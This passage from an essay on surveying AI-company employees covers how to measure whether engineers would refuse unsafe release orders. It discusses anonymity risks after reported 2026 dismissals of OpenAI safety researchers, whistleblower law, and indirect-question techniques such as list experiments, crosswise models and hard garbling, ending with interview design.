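AIWI checks responses in four ways without asking respondents for their identity. It recruits through "verified entry points", which give a first indication that a respondent belongs to a given company. It looks for odd patterns in how people complete the survey and move through its pages. It includes trivial questions that only someone inside these companies should be able to answer. After collecting the data, it removes entries that contradict one another.

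Together, these checks would catch a careless impostor, but probably not a former employee or a well-informed journalist, who could answer the trivia questions correctly. Every question is optional, so a real employee might skip the trivia for fear of revealing where they work, and then look like an outsider.

AIWI's privacy promise has a small inconsistency. At the top of the survey page, AIWI promises "no metadata collection", but in the answers further down it says that it monitors metadata on survey completion. Both statements may be true, since the time someone spends on a page need not identify them. But the employees with the most to lose are likely to read the small print, and the promise would be easier to trust if it listed exactly what AIWI records.

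Naming an employer is optional, so people who fear being traced can still respond. If many leave the question blank, the survey can't compare companies, but AIWI doesn't intend to. It wants to understand how employees across the industry experience risk and disclosure. It argues that because it doesn't rank companies, respondents have no reason to make their employer look better or worse than it is.

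The survey's announced topics are awareness of concerns that someone could raise, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and channels for disclosure, but not refusal. The results may therefore help explain why an engineer who judges a release unsafe stays quiet, but they won't show how many engineers would refuse to prepare it. AIWI says it will publish a report, but web searches in late 2026 found no results from the survey.

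The same group, under its former name OAISIS, ran an earlier anonymous survey. Wilson and colleagues, who include Koch, report from it that AI employees did not know of channels for raising concerns or feared retaliation if they used them. They quote several respondents but left the full analysis for later, so the paper doesn't show how common these views were.

### What respondents risk

One respondent quoted by Wilson and colleagues expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels, rather than dismissal. A manager can leave someone off an important project or give them a lukewarm review, and nobody can prove why. The worst outcome is losing the job and the shares that come with it. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) recall that in 2024 OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign broad agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing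 equity they had already earned. The company apologised and promised not to enforce the terms, but employees who remember the episode know how much money they could lose.

Three dismissals in October 2026 illustrate these risks. On 1 September the technology site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report, describes what followed. Security staff called in Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected that they had passed information about model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Security officers examined the phones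 and found that some of the researchers had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on the app Signal. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October.

OpenAI maintains that the three broke its rules on sensitive information. In its fullest statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company adds that the investigation found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter, but it does not say what the breach was. It also says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and forgives good-faith mistakes. A spokeswoman told the Journal that using Signal was not approved but was not the only reason for the dismissals.

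The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. They also say OpenAI gave them different reasons, which the newsletter Understanding AI compares. Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a hacking incident involving its AI agents. He says that talking to METR was his job and that he received nothing in writing. Balesni was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He says that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal on keeping models' reasoning readable, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

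Wang was told that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company gave her that access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it. She also says that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

The public evidence does not settle which account is right. As Understanding AI points out, a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons not to admit it, so OpenAI's denial can do little to reassure its remaining staff. Dismissed employees also have reasons to present their conduct favourably, and a company may have legitimate grounds for keeping personnel matters private. OpenAI does have secrets to protect. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that federal agents arrested an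 OpenAI engineer that month and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

Twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives have since asked OpenAI what the researchers shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they set a deadline of 13 November and asked the company to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. A news search found no reply.

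### What the dismissals may do to later answers

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues say they are afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. In their open letter, quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three worry that employees are "now unclear on where they stand". These are secondhand accounts from the dismissed researchers, so they don't show how widespread the fear is.

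The case matters for survey design because answering an outside survey is also contact with a third party. Korbak says he was told that trust had broken down because he used "unsanctioned channels". Using a personal phone protects people against monitoring of company laptops, but it does less if the employer later asks to see the phone. A browsing history, a calendar entry for an interview or a confirmation email could show that someone took part. Hiding these traces may not help, since Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI leaders cited the pair's use of disappearing messages as a reason for dismissing them. Korbak calls such messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

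A survey should therefore leave as little as possible on the respondent's device, so it should not require an account, a confirmation email, or a return visit to finish. Written permission from the employer would help more. Anthropic set a partial precedent when it announced that METR would have employee-like access and told staff that they should share information with METR, apart from certain categories such as model architectures. With a similar notice for a survey, employees would know that they may answer and what to leave out.

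Researchers comparing surveys from before and after October 2026 will also have trouble interpreting any change. Suppose 60 engineers answer in August and 36 of them, or 60 per cent, say they would refuse an unsafe directive. In December, 12 of those 36 are too frightened to reply, and the other 48 engineers answer as before. The figure falls to 24 out of 48, or 50 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. A fall could also mean that people have become less willing to refuse after seeing what might happen to them. Asking respondents what they expect their employer to do to someone who refuses would help distinguish these explanations, at least among those who still answer.

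### Duties and legal protections

Most employees at AI developers have signed confidentiality agreements. OpenAI's policy allows employees to raise concerns but forbids them to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures such as certain reports to government agencies. An engineer's opinion about what they would do is unlikely to be a trade secret, but their explanation might contain one. Researchers should tell respondents not to name unreleased models or describe their designs, and should repeat this instruction beside any question with space for comments.

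California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first US state law with whistleblower protection specifically for AI workers. It protects employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing serious safety risks when they report certain dangers to the authorities or to people in the company who can act on them. Transformer notes that the law defines employees more narrowly than an earlier bill the governor vetoed, and sets a higher threshold for what they may disclose.

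A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and the EU's AI Act adds protections for those who work with AI companies. Neither helps much when a company's order is dangerous but legal. In June 2025, Wilson and colleagues found the same gap in US federal law and contrasted it with aviation, where employees may refuse work that they reasonably believe violates safety rules.

US labour law protects most private-sector employees, though not supervisors, when they act together over pay or working conditions. This "concerted activity" could include discussing a grievance with colleagues or stopping work together. The protection is less certain for a stoppage over a model's danger to the public, because the complaint may not concern the employees' own working conditions.

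Most of these protections apply to people who report to their employer or a public authority, and answers to an outside questionnaire go to neither. Researchers therefore shouldn't tell respondents that whistleblower law protects their answers. It is safer to promise that nobody will be able to find out what they said.

### How a table can identify someone

Removing names isn't always enough to keep that promise. Suppose five engineers and their team lead, who all prepare training runs at one company, answer a survey. The researcher hides the lead's answer because it is the only one in its row, and publishes the rest.

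| Group | Number who answered | Number who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 5 | 2 |
| Team lead | 1 | Hidden |
| Whole team | 6 | 3 |

Subtracting 2 from 3 shows that the lead would refuse. Anyone at the company knows who leads the team, so the lead's manager can learn from the table something that the lead may have told no one else.

The problem grows quickly as researchers add categories. Six companies, eight kinds of team and four levels of seniority make 192 combinations, so if 300 people answer, there are fewer than two people per combination on average. With only two broad job types at each company, there are 12 combinations and an average of 25 people in each.

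Coarse categories like these are one remedy. Researchers can also set a minimum cell size, so that no published figure describes fewer than, say, ten people. If they hide one row, they must also hide a second row or the total, because readers could otherwise calculate the hidden figure by subtraction. Even in a large group, a unanimous answer reveals what each member said. If a table would show that 12 out of 12 engineers would secretly slow their work, the researchers should merge that group with another before publishing.

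The raw data should stay private because a colleague could recognize someone from a row without a name. If the row shows that the person joined in 2023, works on servers, holds a senior post and once took a concern to the board, the colleague may know only one person who fits. Other researchers can still check the analysis by sending their calculations to whoever holds the data, who runs them and returns only the totals.

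Written comments need at least as much care. According to a collection of cases from AIWI, anonymous insiders disclosed in February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents. The team used it to compare news stories based on leaks with internal communications and identify who had known the information. A company could do the same with a survey comment published word for word. Paraphrasing the comment removes the writer's style, but an unusual fact in it may still identify the writer.

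AIWI also says that OpenAI has subpoenaed nonprofit critics. A survey organisation can't hand over records it no longer has, which is a strong reason to destroy identifying records early. The drawback is that researchers could then no longer contact the same people to see whether they did what they had predicted.

These protections work worst for the employees whose answers matter most. If only two people know how to run the servers for a release, a minimum cell size of ten prevents researchers from publishing their answers separately, and a wider category mixes those answers with those of colleagues the company could replace. Pooling people in similar roles across six companies might produce a group large enough to report, but the result wouldn't describe any single company. Researchers who need an estimate for one company can instead use questions that conceal each person's answer even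 from them.

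## Questions that hide the individual's answer

An indirect question conceals each respondent's position but still lets researchers estimate the group's. For example, an engineer might report how many of five statements are true of her without saying which ones, so even someone with the raw data could not be sure what she would do. Hiding individual answers also makes the group estimate less precise, so these questions need many respondents. They might help in a survey of several hundred engineers, but they can't help if the group of interest is two people who know how to run the servers.

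### Biases in both directions

On most sensitive subjects, researchers know which answer people will hide. For example, few people falsely claim to have taken a bribe. Readiness to refuse an unsafe directive is harder to measure because engineers may conceal it from an employer or exaggerate it to look principled. Either can be preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a view other than one's own because of social or career pressure.

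*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) argues that a question's sensitivity distorts an answer only if the respondent has an audience in mind and believes that this audience could work out the answer, that it prefers a particular answer, and that giving a different one would have bad consequences. An employer who might trace the answers can be such an audience. So can the respondent, because people also answer in ways that protect their opinion of themselves.

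Indirect questions address the second condition by making it harder for an audience to infer a person's answer. They don't remove self-flattery, because people still know what they are answering. Suppose 40 of 100 engineers privately intend to refuse an order, but 10 of them say otherwise because they fear their employer. Of the other 60, 12 don't like to admit, even to themselves, that they would comply, so they say they would refuse. A direct question gives 42 per cent, which is close to the true 40 only because the two errors nearly cancel. An indirect question that completely removes the fear gives 52 per cent, because the error from self-flattery remains.

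Nor do any of these methods touch the gap between a sincere intention and later conduct.

### List experiments

In a list experiment, researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. The control group reads a few harmless statements, and each person reports how many are true without saying which. The other group reads the same statements plus the sensitive one. A list for AI staff might contain:

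- I reviewed a colleague's code last week.
- I have published a paper in the past year.
- I would move abroad for a better job.
- I have worked at more than two companies.
- I would refuse to prepare a model for release after it failed a safety test. *(second group only)*

The estimated share who would refuse is the difference in means:

π = (average count with the sensitive statement) − (average count without it)

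If the averages are 2.45 and 2.10, the difference of 0.35 means that an estimated 35 per cent would refuse. This estimate is right on average if people are assigned to the lists at random, the extra statement doesn't change how they answer the other four, and they count the extra statement truthfully. The method doesn't protect someone who reads the longer list and answers "five", which reveals that she would refuse, or "zero", which reveals that she would not. Researchers therefore mix common statements with rare ones, and choose some that seldom apply to the same person.

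The main problem with a list experiment is its imprecision. With 300 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in the counts, the 95 per cent margin is 1.96 × √(1/300 + 1/300), or about 16 percentage points. If the estimate is 35 per cent, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 51 per cent. A direct question to all 600 people would have a margin of about 4 points. Blair and colleagues found a similar loss of precision using typical values from past studies, with a list experiment having about 14 times the variance of a direct question.

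Reducing the margin of error to 4 points would take almost 10,000 respondents. That is more than half of all employees at frontier developers, if the petition-based guess of 13,900 to 17,300 is roughly right. At a company with 100 engineers, a list experiment that reached every one would still have a margin of nearly 40 points, because the lists are assigned at random. A direct question answered by all 100 would have no sampling error.

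Researchers can recover some precision by giving everyone two lists with different harmless statements. Each person sees the sensitive statement in only one of them. This roughly halves the variance, which cuts the margin of error for 600 people from 16 points to about 11. Most surveys of AI staff are still too small to compare groups. Blair and colleagues calculate that with 2,000 respondents, a standard list experiment can reliably detect only differences of more than 20 points between two groups. A researcher with 600 respondents therefore couldn't use one to tell whether safety teams are somewhat more willing to refuse than product teams.

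### The crosswise model

The crosswise model asks everyone the same question, which makes better use of a small sample. Respondents read two statements:

- A: I would refuse to prepare a model for release after it failed a safety test.
- B: My mother was born in October, November or December.

They then choose between "both are true or neither is true" and "exactly one is true". Researchers never learn whether B is true for a particular person, but they know it is true for about a quarter of people.

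Let π be the share for whom A is true, p the known probability of B, and λ the share who answer "both or neither". If the statements are unrelated, then

λ = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)

and solving for π gives

π = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

With p = 0.25 and λ = 0.575, π is (−0.175) / (−0.5), or 35 per cent. The margin of error for 600 people is about 8 points, half that of the list experiment. For employees, statement B should concern something the company doesn't know, because an employer has its staff's own birthdays on file and could use them to decode the answers.

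*A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents* (Atsusaka and Stevenson, 2020) describes the privacy protection as full. Neither answer proves whether a respondent would refuse, but an answer can still raise or lower suspicion. In this example, 62 per cent of those who choose "exactly one" would refuse, compared with 15 per cent of those who choose "both or neither". An engineer who worked this out would know which answer was safer.

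Most people won't work it out, and some won't follow the instructions at all. Estimates of the share who answer crosswise questions more or less at random run from 12 to 30 per cent, according to Atsusaka and Stevenson. Random answers pull the result towards 50 per cent. If a share r answers at random, the survey will on average report

(1 − r)π + 0.5r

Suppose 10 per cent answer at random and the true share is 5 per cent. The survey estimate would be 0.9 × 5 + 5, or 9.5 per cent, almost double the true share. A true 35 per cent would appear as 36.5 per cent, which hardly matters. The method is therefore riskier for rare responses, such as secretly slowing one's work, than for those a third or half of the staff might give.

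To correct for random answers, Atsusaka and Stevenson add an anchor, a second crosswise question about something sensitive whose true frequency researchers already know. A survey of AI staff could use "I have published my employer's newest model online without permission", which should be true of nobody. If the estimate for the anchor is 5 per cent instead of zero, about 10 per cent of people are answering at random, and the 9.5 per cent in the example corrects to 5. This assumes that people are equally careless on both questions. Schnapp, in *Sensitive Question Techniques and Careless Responding*, instead adjusts for the random answers that respondents report themselves, so the correction depends on careless respondents reporting that they answered at random.

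An extended version gives two halves of the sample different values of p, such as 25 and 75 per cent, and checks whether the two estimates agree. People who always pick the same option make the estimates disagree. Random answers pull both estimates towards 50 per cent, so the check does not detect them. *Controlling social desirability bias* used this version to measure Islamophobia on a university campus and obtained a higher estimate than a direct question did. The estimates from the two halves agreed, but the researchers could not tell whether the higher figure came from more honest answers or more careless ones. *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2024) addresses this problem.

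### Known votes in Mississippi

Researchers can seldom compare answers to sensitive questions with the truth. *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, by Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, compared them with the result of a 2011 Mississippi referendum on declaring that life begins at conception. A poll the day before found 44 per cent of likely voters opposed, but 57.6 per cent voted no. The researchers chose 19 counties where the "no" vote had been unusually high, and interviewed by telephone 2,655 people who had voted, according to official records.

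The researchers used two other methods besides a direct question and a list. In an endorsement experiment, everyone rated the state's governor, but half were first told that he had campaigned for the measure. A lower rating in that half suggests opposition to the measure. In randomised response, people privately tossed a coin and answered "yes" if it landed heads or if they had voted yes. An interviewer who hears "yes" can't tell whether it reflects the coin or the vote. Because the coin lands heads about half the time, the share who voted yes can be estimated as twice the share who answered "yes", minus one.

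| Method | Average error in the estimated "no" vote, by county | Share who gave no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 23.6 points too low | 19% |
| List experiment | 14.9 points too low | About 2% |
| Endorsement experiment | 6.9 points too high | Under 1% |
| Randomised response | 4.0 points too high | 13% |

The errors in the table are averages of county estimates, adjusted for who took part. In the raw data from all 19 counties combined, 68.4 per cent of those who answered the randomised question said "yes". Doubling that and subtracting 100 gives 37 per cent who had voted yes, which leaves 63 per cent who had voted no. The official "no" share in those counties was 65.3 per cent. The list experiment put it at 44 per cent, only slightly closer than the 40 per cent from the direct question, counting only people who answered yes or no.

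This is good evidence that a direct question can give very inaccurate results and that randomised response can correct much of the error. But some people may not have tossed the coin. When the researchers asked how an earlier practice toss had landed, 65 per cent of those who replied said heads. If the people who didn't toss answered "yes", the corrected estimate would be 55 per cent for "no", which is still more accurate than the direct question's result. The list experiment also failed a statistical test of its assumptions, so a better list might have given a more accurate estimate.

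Engineers at an AI developer have more to fear than the voters did, because their employer could dismiss them. Survey estimates for the voters could also be checked against recorded county results, but nobody has a count of how many engineers privately intend to refuse unsafe directives.

### False positives and the size of the bias

When researchers don't know the true answer, they usually compare a direct question with an indirect one and trust whichever gives the higher estimate of the embarrassing behaviour. Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, showed how this can mislead. They surveyed 1,685 members of a German online panel about health, randomly giving one third direct questions and two thirds crosswise questions. Two of the questions were about things true of almost nobody in the panel: having received a donated organ and having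 had Chagas disease, a tropical infection.

The direct questions correctly found that almost nobody had received an organ or had had Chagas disease, but the crosswise model put the rates at 8 and 5 per cent. Its estimate of excessive drinking was also 12 percentage points higher than the direct question's, which earlier researchers would have taken as a sign that people were answering more honestly. Höglinger and Diekmann tested several explanations for the false positives, including unsuitable innocuous questions and people rushing through the instructions, but each explained only some of them.

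They also compared people's answers about whether they had completed the main German school-leaving qualification with what the same people had said earlier. About 7 per cent of the crosswise answers were false positives, but false negatives cancelled them out, so the overall estimate was nearly right. The same could have happened in Mississippi, where the researchers knew how counties had voted but not how individuals had.

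A higher estimate is even weaker evidence of honesty when the survey asks about readiness to refuse. If the direct question gives 20 per cent and the crosswise model gives 30, engineers who were afraid to answer directly may have answered honestly, or careless answers may have moved the estimate towards 50. Every crosswise survey of AI staff should therefore include at least one statement that is true of nobody, to detect careless answering.

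Hiding individual answers can make estimates much less precise, which a small bias in direct answers wouldn't justify, so it also matters how much fear distorts those answers. Blair and colleagues compared list experiments with direct questions in 264 cases up to the end of 2017 and found that the gap was typically smaller than 10 percentage points. Direct questions underestimated vote buying by an average of 8 points across 19 studies. In studies of racial and religious prejudice, the average gap was indistinguishable from zero. The largest average gap was in 21 studies of support for authoritarian governments, where people asked directly overstated their support by 14 points.

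Employees of an AI company may fear their employer learning their answers, as citizens may fear an authoritarian government learning theirs. The company can't imprison them, but it can penalize them in other ways. A bias of 5 to 15 points from fear alone seems a reasonable guess for a company with a recent dispute over dismissals, though no study in the comparison covers such a case. Blair and colleagues also caution that the list experiments were often too imprecise to detect moderate biases. In 98 of the 264 experiments, the sample was so small that a direct question would probably have been more accurate.

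### When the feared reader is the employer

Chassang and Zehnder (2024) argue in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* that theory predicts randomised response will do no better than a direct question in organisations where people fear retaliation. An engineer who fears her employer may want to avoid even slight suspicion, so she may answer "no" when a coin tells her to say "yes, I would refuse". They propose hard garbling, in which the survey software changes a random share of the "no" answers to "yes" before anyone sees them. Respondents don't have to follow special instructions, and those who really said "yes" can point out that the software may have changed their answer.

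*Secure Survey Design in Organizations* reports laboratory experiments in which hard garbling worked better than direct questions, but randomised response also worked better than theory had predicted. In an earlier version of the paper, however, Chassang and Zehnder (2019) found that participants' behaviour moved towards the theoretical prediction once they could learn from how others had behaved, and concluded that organisations could not use randomised response systematically. Randomised response might therefore work in a single survey even if it would fail when repeated every year.

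The arithmetic of hard garbling is simple. If the software changes a share g of the "no" answers and the final data contain a share R of "yes" answers, the original share was

(R − g) / (1 − g)

Suppose 35 per cent of engineers say they would refuse, and the software changes a fifth of the other answers to "yes". The recorded share of "yes" answers is then 35 + 0.2 × 65 = 48 per cent, and the formula recovers the original share, (0.48 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 35 per cent. With 600 respondents, the margin of error is only about 5 points.

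That precision comes with weaker protection, because 73 per cent of the people recorded as refusers really said "yes". If the software instead changes half of the "no" answers to "yes", that share falls to 52 per cent, but the margin of error grows to 7.5 points. Everyone recorded as "no" really said "no", so the method protects only people who say "yes". It would suit a question about secretly slowing work, where "yes" is dangerous to admit and probably rare. If 5 per cent said "yes" and the software changed a fifth of the other answers, only about one recorded "yes" in five would be real.

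The best workplace evidence comes from garment workers in Bangladesh. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, by González Torres, Boudreau and colleagues, reports that hard garbling raised reports of physical harassment by 290 per cent (from 1.5 to roughly 6 per cent), sexual harassment by 271 per cent (from 1.8 to roughly 7 per cent) and threatening behaviour by 45 per cent (from 9.9 to roughly 14 per cent). Neither trying to build rapport nor removing team names from the answers increased reporting. Being able to deny an answer seems to have mattered more to these workers than removing a label that could help to identify them.

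Nobody knows the true amount of harassment, so this comparison too rests partly on the assumption that more reports are more accurate. But the respondents answered ordinary questions, so widespread confusion is a less likely explanation for the additional reports than it would be in a crosswise survey. AI engineers would also have to believe that the software changes the answers and doesn't store the originals. They know enough about software to doubt this, or to check it if the researchers publish the code and let an independent organisation run it. Those who still distrust the software might prefer to randomise their answers themselves by flipping a coin.

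### Asking what colleagues would do

Another approach is to ask about other people: "Of ten colleagues who do work like yours, how many would refuse to prepare this release?" An engineer can answer without admitting that she would comply or claiming that she would be brave enough to refuse. The answer also shows how many colleagues she would expect to join her if she refused.

The weakness of asking about colleagues is projection, the tendency to assume that others think as we do. Suppose 35 per cent of engineers would refuse. Those who would refuse guess on average that 60 per cent of colleagues would too, and the rest guess 30 per cent. The average guess is 0.35 × 60 + 0.65 × 30, or 40.5 per cent. If refusers are more willing to take part and make up 70 per cent of respondents, the average rises to 51 per cent. Asking about colleagues is therefore still subject to non-response bias.

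Employees can also underestimate how many of their colleagues would refuse. If everyone hides their doubts at work, each engineer sees only compliant colleagues and may conclude that she is alone. When many respondents say they would refuse but guess that few colleagues would, hidden doubts might explain the gap. The respondents might equally be exaggerating their own willingness to refuse and judging their colleagues accurately.

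Researchers can also ask respondents what share of the people who would refuse would admit it in a survey. If 35 per cent say they would refuse, and respondents think on average that 70 per cent of true refusers would admit it, the implied share of refusers is 35 / 0.70, or 50 per cent. This estimate is only as good as the guess about honesty. In a survey of US psychologists about questionable research practices, fewer than 2 per cent admitted falsifying data, but combining the admissions with respondents' guesses about other psychologists produced an estimate of 9 per cent. Those guesses may reflect real misconduct that psychologists would not admit to, but reading about recent scandals may also have inflated them.

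### Rewarding honest answers

That survey also tested a way of rewarding honesty when nobody can check the truth. Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised the scoring rule, known as Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. The score for the answer is

log (actual share giving the answer ÷ typical prediction of that share)

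where the typical prediction is a geometric mean. The rule adds a separate reward for accurate predictions.

An answer scores well if it is more common than people expected. Suppose 35 per cent of engineers say they would refuse, but the typical prediction was 25 per cent. "Refuse" then scores log(35/25), or about 0.34. If the other 65 per cent say they would comply, and the typical prediction was 75 per cent, "comply" scores about −0.14.

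The rule uses people's tendency to project their own views onto others, which makes questions about colleagues unreliable. An engineer who would refuse counts herself as evidence that people refuse, so she will tend to estimate that refusal is more common than other people do. She should therefore expect "refuse" to be more common than they predict, which makes it her best answer under the rule. Likewise, someone who would comply should expect "comply" to be more common than others predict. The argument requires a large group whose members treat their own views as evidence in this way and expect each other to answer honestly.

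The researchers emailed 5,964 psychologists at major US universities, and 2,155 responded. They told one group that the size of a donation to a charity of the respondent's choice would depend on how truthful the answers were according to the scoring rule. This group received a link to an article about the rule, but no explanation of the formula. They told the other group only that a donation would follow.

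With the incentive, the share of respondents who admitted stopping data collection early because they had the desired result rose from 15.6 to 22.5 per cent. The share who admitted presenting an unexpected finding as a prediction rose from 27 to 35 per cent. The share who admitted falsifying data rose from 0.6 to 1.7 per cent, which could be due to chance. The incentive made little difference for six of the ten practices in the survey. The average admission rate for the nine practices other than falsification rose from 33.0 to 36.6 per cent.

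Those gains are modest, and they show only that more people admitted something. A question's wording can matter far more. Between 63 and 67 per cent of the US psychologists admitted failing to report all of a study's measures, but a later German survey, which used different wording and a different definition of prevalence, estimated the rate at below 10 per cent.

Donating to charity avoids paying AI staff by name, and the scoring might discourage some casual exaggeration. But it gives an engineer little reason to be candid if she thinks she could lose her job and shares by answering honestly. It also can't correct the answer of someone who sincerely but wrongly believes she would refuse. A group could also manipulate the scoring by agreeing to answer "refuse" and to predict that few others will.

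### Choosing a method

Some methods are too imprecise to use with small samples, whichever way the bias runs. The table gives approximate 95 per cent margins of error when the true share is 35 per cent. The coin column also applies to software that changes half of the "no" answers. The last column shows how large the bias in a direct question must be before a list experiment is likely to be more accurate.

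| Respondents | Direct | Coin | Crosswise | List | Bias needed to prefer a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9 | ±18 | ±19 | ±39 | 19 points |
| 200 | ±7 | ±13 | ±14 | ±28 | 14 points |
| 600 | ±4 | ±7.5 | ±8 | ±16 | 8 points |
| 1,500 | ±2 | ±5 | ±5 | ±10 | 5 points |

With fewer than about 200 respondents, researchers should normally ask directly and focus on anonymous invitations and safe data handling. Hard garbling could be worth its wider margin of error at a company where they have good reason to expect fear to distort the answers by well over 10 percentage points.

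With 200 to 1,000 respondents, the choice of method depends on which bias the survey's organisers are worried about. If they mainly expect staff to hide their readiness to refuse, hard garbling by a trusted outside organisation is the best choice, with a coin flip as a substitute for people who distrust software. The crosswise model is reasonable for responses that are neither rare nor nearly universal, provided the survey includes an anchor. With more than 1,000 respondents, which in practice means pooling several companies, a double list experiment becomes possible, but it is less precise than the other methods and only worth using if it has another advantage, such as simpler instructions.

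If researchers mainly expect exaggeration, hiding individual answers won't remove the exaggeration that respondents themselves believe. A direct question about a detailed vignette, followed by one about colleagues, gives more precise estimates than hiding the answers and makes it harder for respondents to flatter themselves.

Researchers who can't predict which way direct answers will be biased can randomly give half the sample a direct question and the other half one whose answers are garbled. With 600 respondents and half of the "no" answers changed, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 points. If the garbled question gives an estimate of 50 per cent and the direct one 30, fear is probably suppressing answers, and the direct figure understates what staff say they intend. If the two agree, fear may be weak or its effect too small for the survey to detect, and staff may still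 be exaggerating equally in both halves.

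## Interviewing current and former employees

A survey can estimate how many engineers would refuse to release a model that failed a safety test, and interviews with a few of them can show how such an order reaches a team. The order may never be explicit. For example, a manager might bring the launch date forward, someone might write a memo calling the test flawed, and three engineers might each do part of the work without seeing the result.

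Interviews can also turn up reasons that a survey writer would not have thought to list. Jeremie Harris runs Gladstone AI, which interviewed staff at AI developers for a report to the US State Department. In TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, he says that many who confided in his team expected to lose influence over later decisions if they blew the whistle publicly. A questionnaire that offered only "I might be dismissed" and "I am loyal to my team" would have missed this. A law against dismissing whistleblowers would also do little to stop an employer from keeping them on but excluding them from decisions.

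Interviews also work for groups too small for statistics, such as the only two people at a company who know how to run its servers, but their accounts may be hard to publish anonymously.

### Starting from something that happened

An interviewer who asks "Would you refuse an unsafe order?" will get answers as vague as a survey's. The critical-incident method instead asks about particular events in which the interviewee took part. An hour's interview could go in this order:

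1. **The event.** "Think of the last time someone asked you to do work that you or a colleague thought might be unsafe. What was the work?"
2. **Date and role.** "When was this? What was your job then, and who gave the instruction?"
3. **Conduct.** "What did you do in the week after that? What did the others do? What happened to anyone who objected?"
4. **Reasons.** "Why did you do that? What else did you consider?"
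5. **What would have changed it.** "What would have led you to act differently?"
6. **A hypothetical case.** The interviewee reads a vignette and says what he or she would do.

The interviewer first asks about the last such event because people asked for the most serious one tend to pick a dramatic story. The question avoids the word "refuse" so that people who followed the instruction can answer it too. Some people will have no event to report, and the interviewer should record that as an answer.

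The date of an event lets researchers check the account against other records. It also stops people from describing past events as if they had always held their present position. A senior engineer who could refuse safely today may have been a new hire on a work visa at the time.

When interviewers ask first what an employee did and then why, it is harder for the employee to make the story neater than the events were. An engineer who starts with her reasons may say that she cares about safety and therefore "pushed back". If the interviewer first asks what she did that week, she may recall making one comment in a meeting and preparing the release the same afternoon, which is compliance with an objection on the scale of responses.

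Answers to the fifth question are guesses, but about a situation the person has been in. If several engineers say they would have refused had one colleague done so first, researchers can test this in a vignette experiment that varies the colleagues' behaviour. The hypothetical case comes last because someone who has just promised to refuse would be tempted to remember acting more bravely in the past than they did. Asking about the past first may also lead an engineer who has just described complying to make a more modest prediction.

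Interviews should be semi-structured, meaning that the interviewer is free to follow up on unexpected answers. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on 17 such interviews with AI safety experts, who disagreed with the field's standard views more than the interviewers had expected. Interviewers who expect engineers to talk about fear should likewise be able to find out if the engineers thought the release was fine.

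Interviewees can still misremember. If the released model later causes harm, people who had only a passing doubt may sincerely remember a firm objection. Face-to-face interviews can also increase the pressure to seem principled.

### Who agrees to talk

Former employees can usually speak more freely than current ones, but their reasons for leaving may be connected to the question. Suppose a company orders 100 engineers to release an unsafe model. Of these, 85 comply, 10 refuse and 5 resign. Over the next year, 4 of the refusers and 6 of the compliers also leave. Of the 15 engineers who have left, 9 (60 per cent) resisted the order, compared with 15 per cent of the original 100.

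Former employees can still hold many of their old company's assumptions. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* discusses David Robinson, who led the team that wrote OpenAI's safety documentation and then resigned. It finds his perspective useful, partly because he did not come from Silicon Valley, but notes that it is hard to work anywhere for three years without absorbing many of its assumptions.

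Current employees who volunteer for interviews are likely to be either the most worried, who want the public to know, or the most loyal, who want to defend the company. An engineer who had mild doubts, did the work and forgot about it has little reason to volunteer, even though people like her may decide whether a release goes ahead.

If each interviewee recommends the next, the bias towards like-minded colleagues shrinks as the chain gets longer. Suppose half of all engineers are worried, and everyone recommends a like-minded colleague 80 per cent of the time. If the chain starts with a worried engineer, the first person recommended has an 80 per cent chance of being worried, the second has a 68 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and the third has a chance of about 61 per cent. Ten short chains that all start in a safety team will therefore give a more biased sample than a few long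 ones that start in different departments.

### Finding the people who complied

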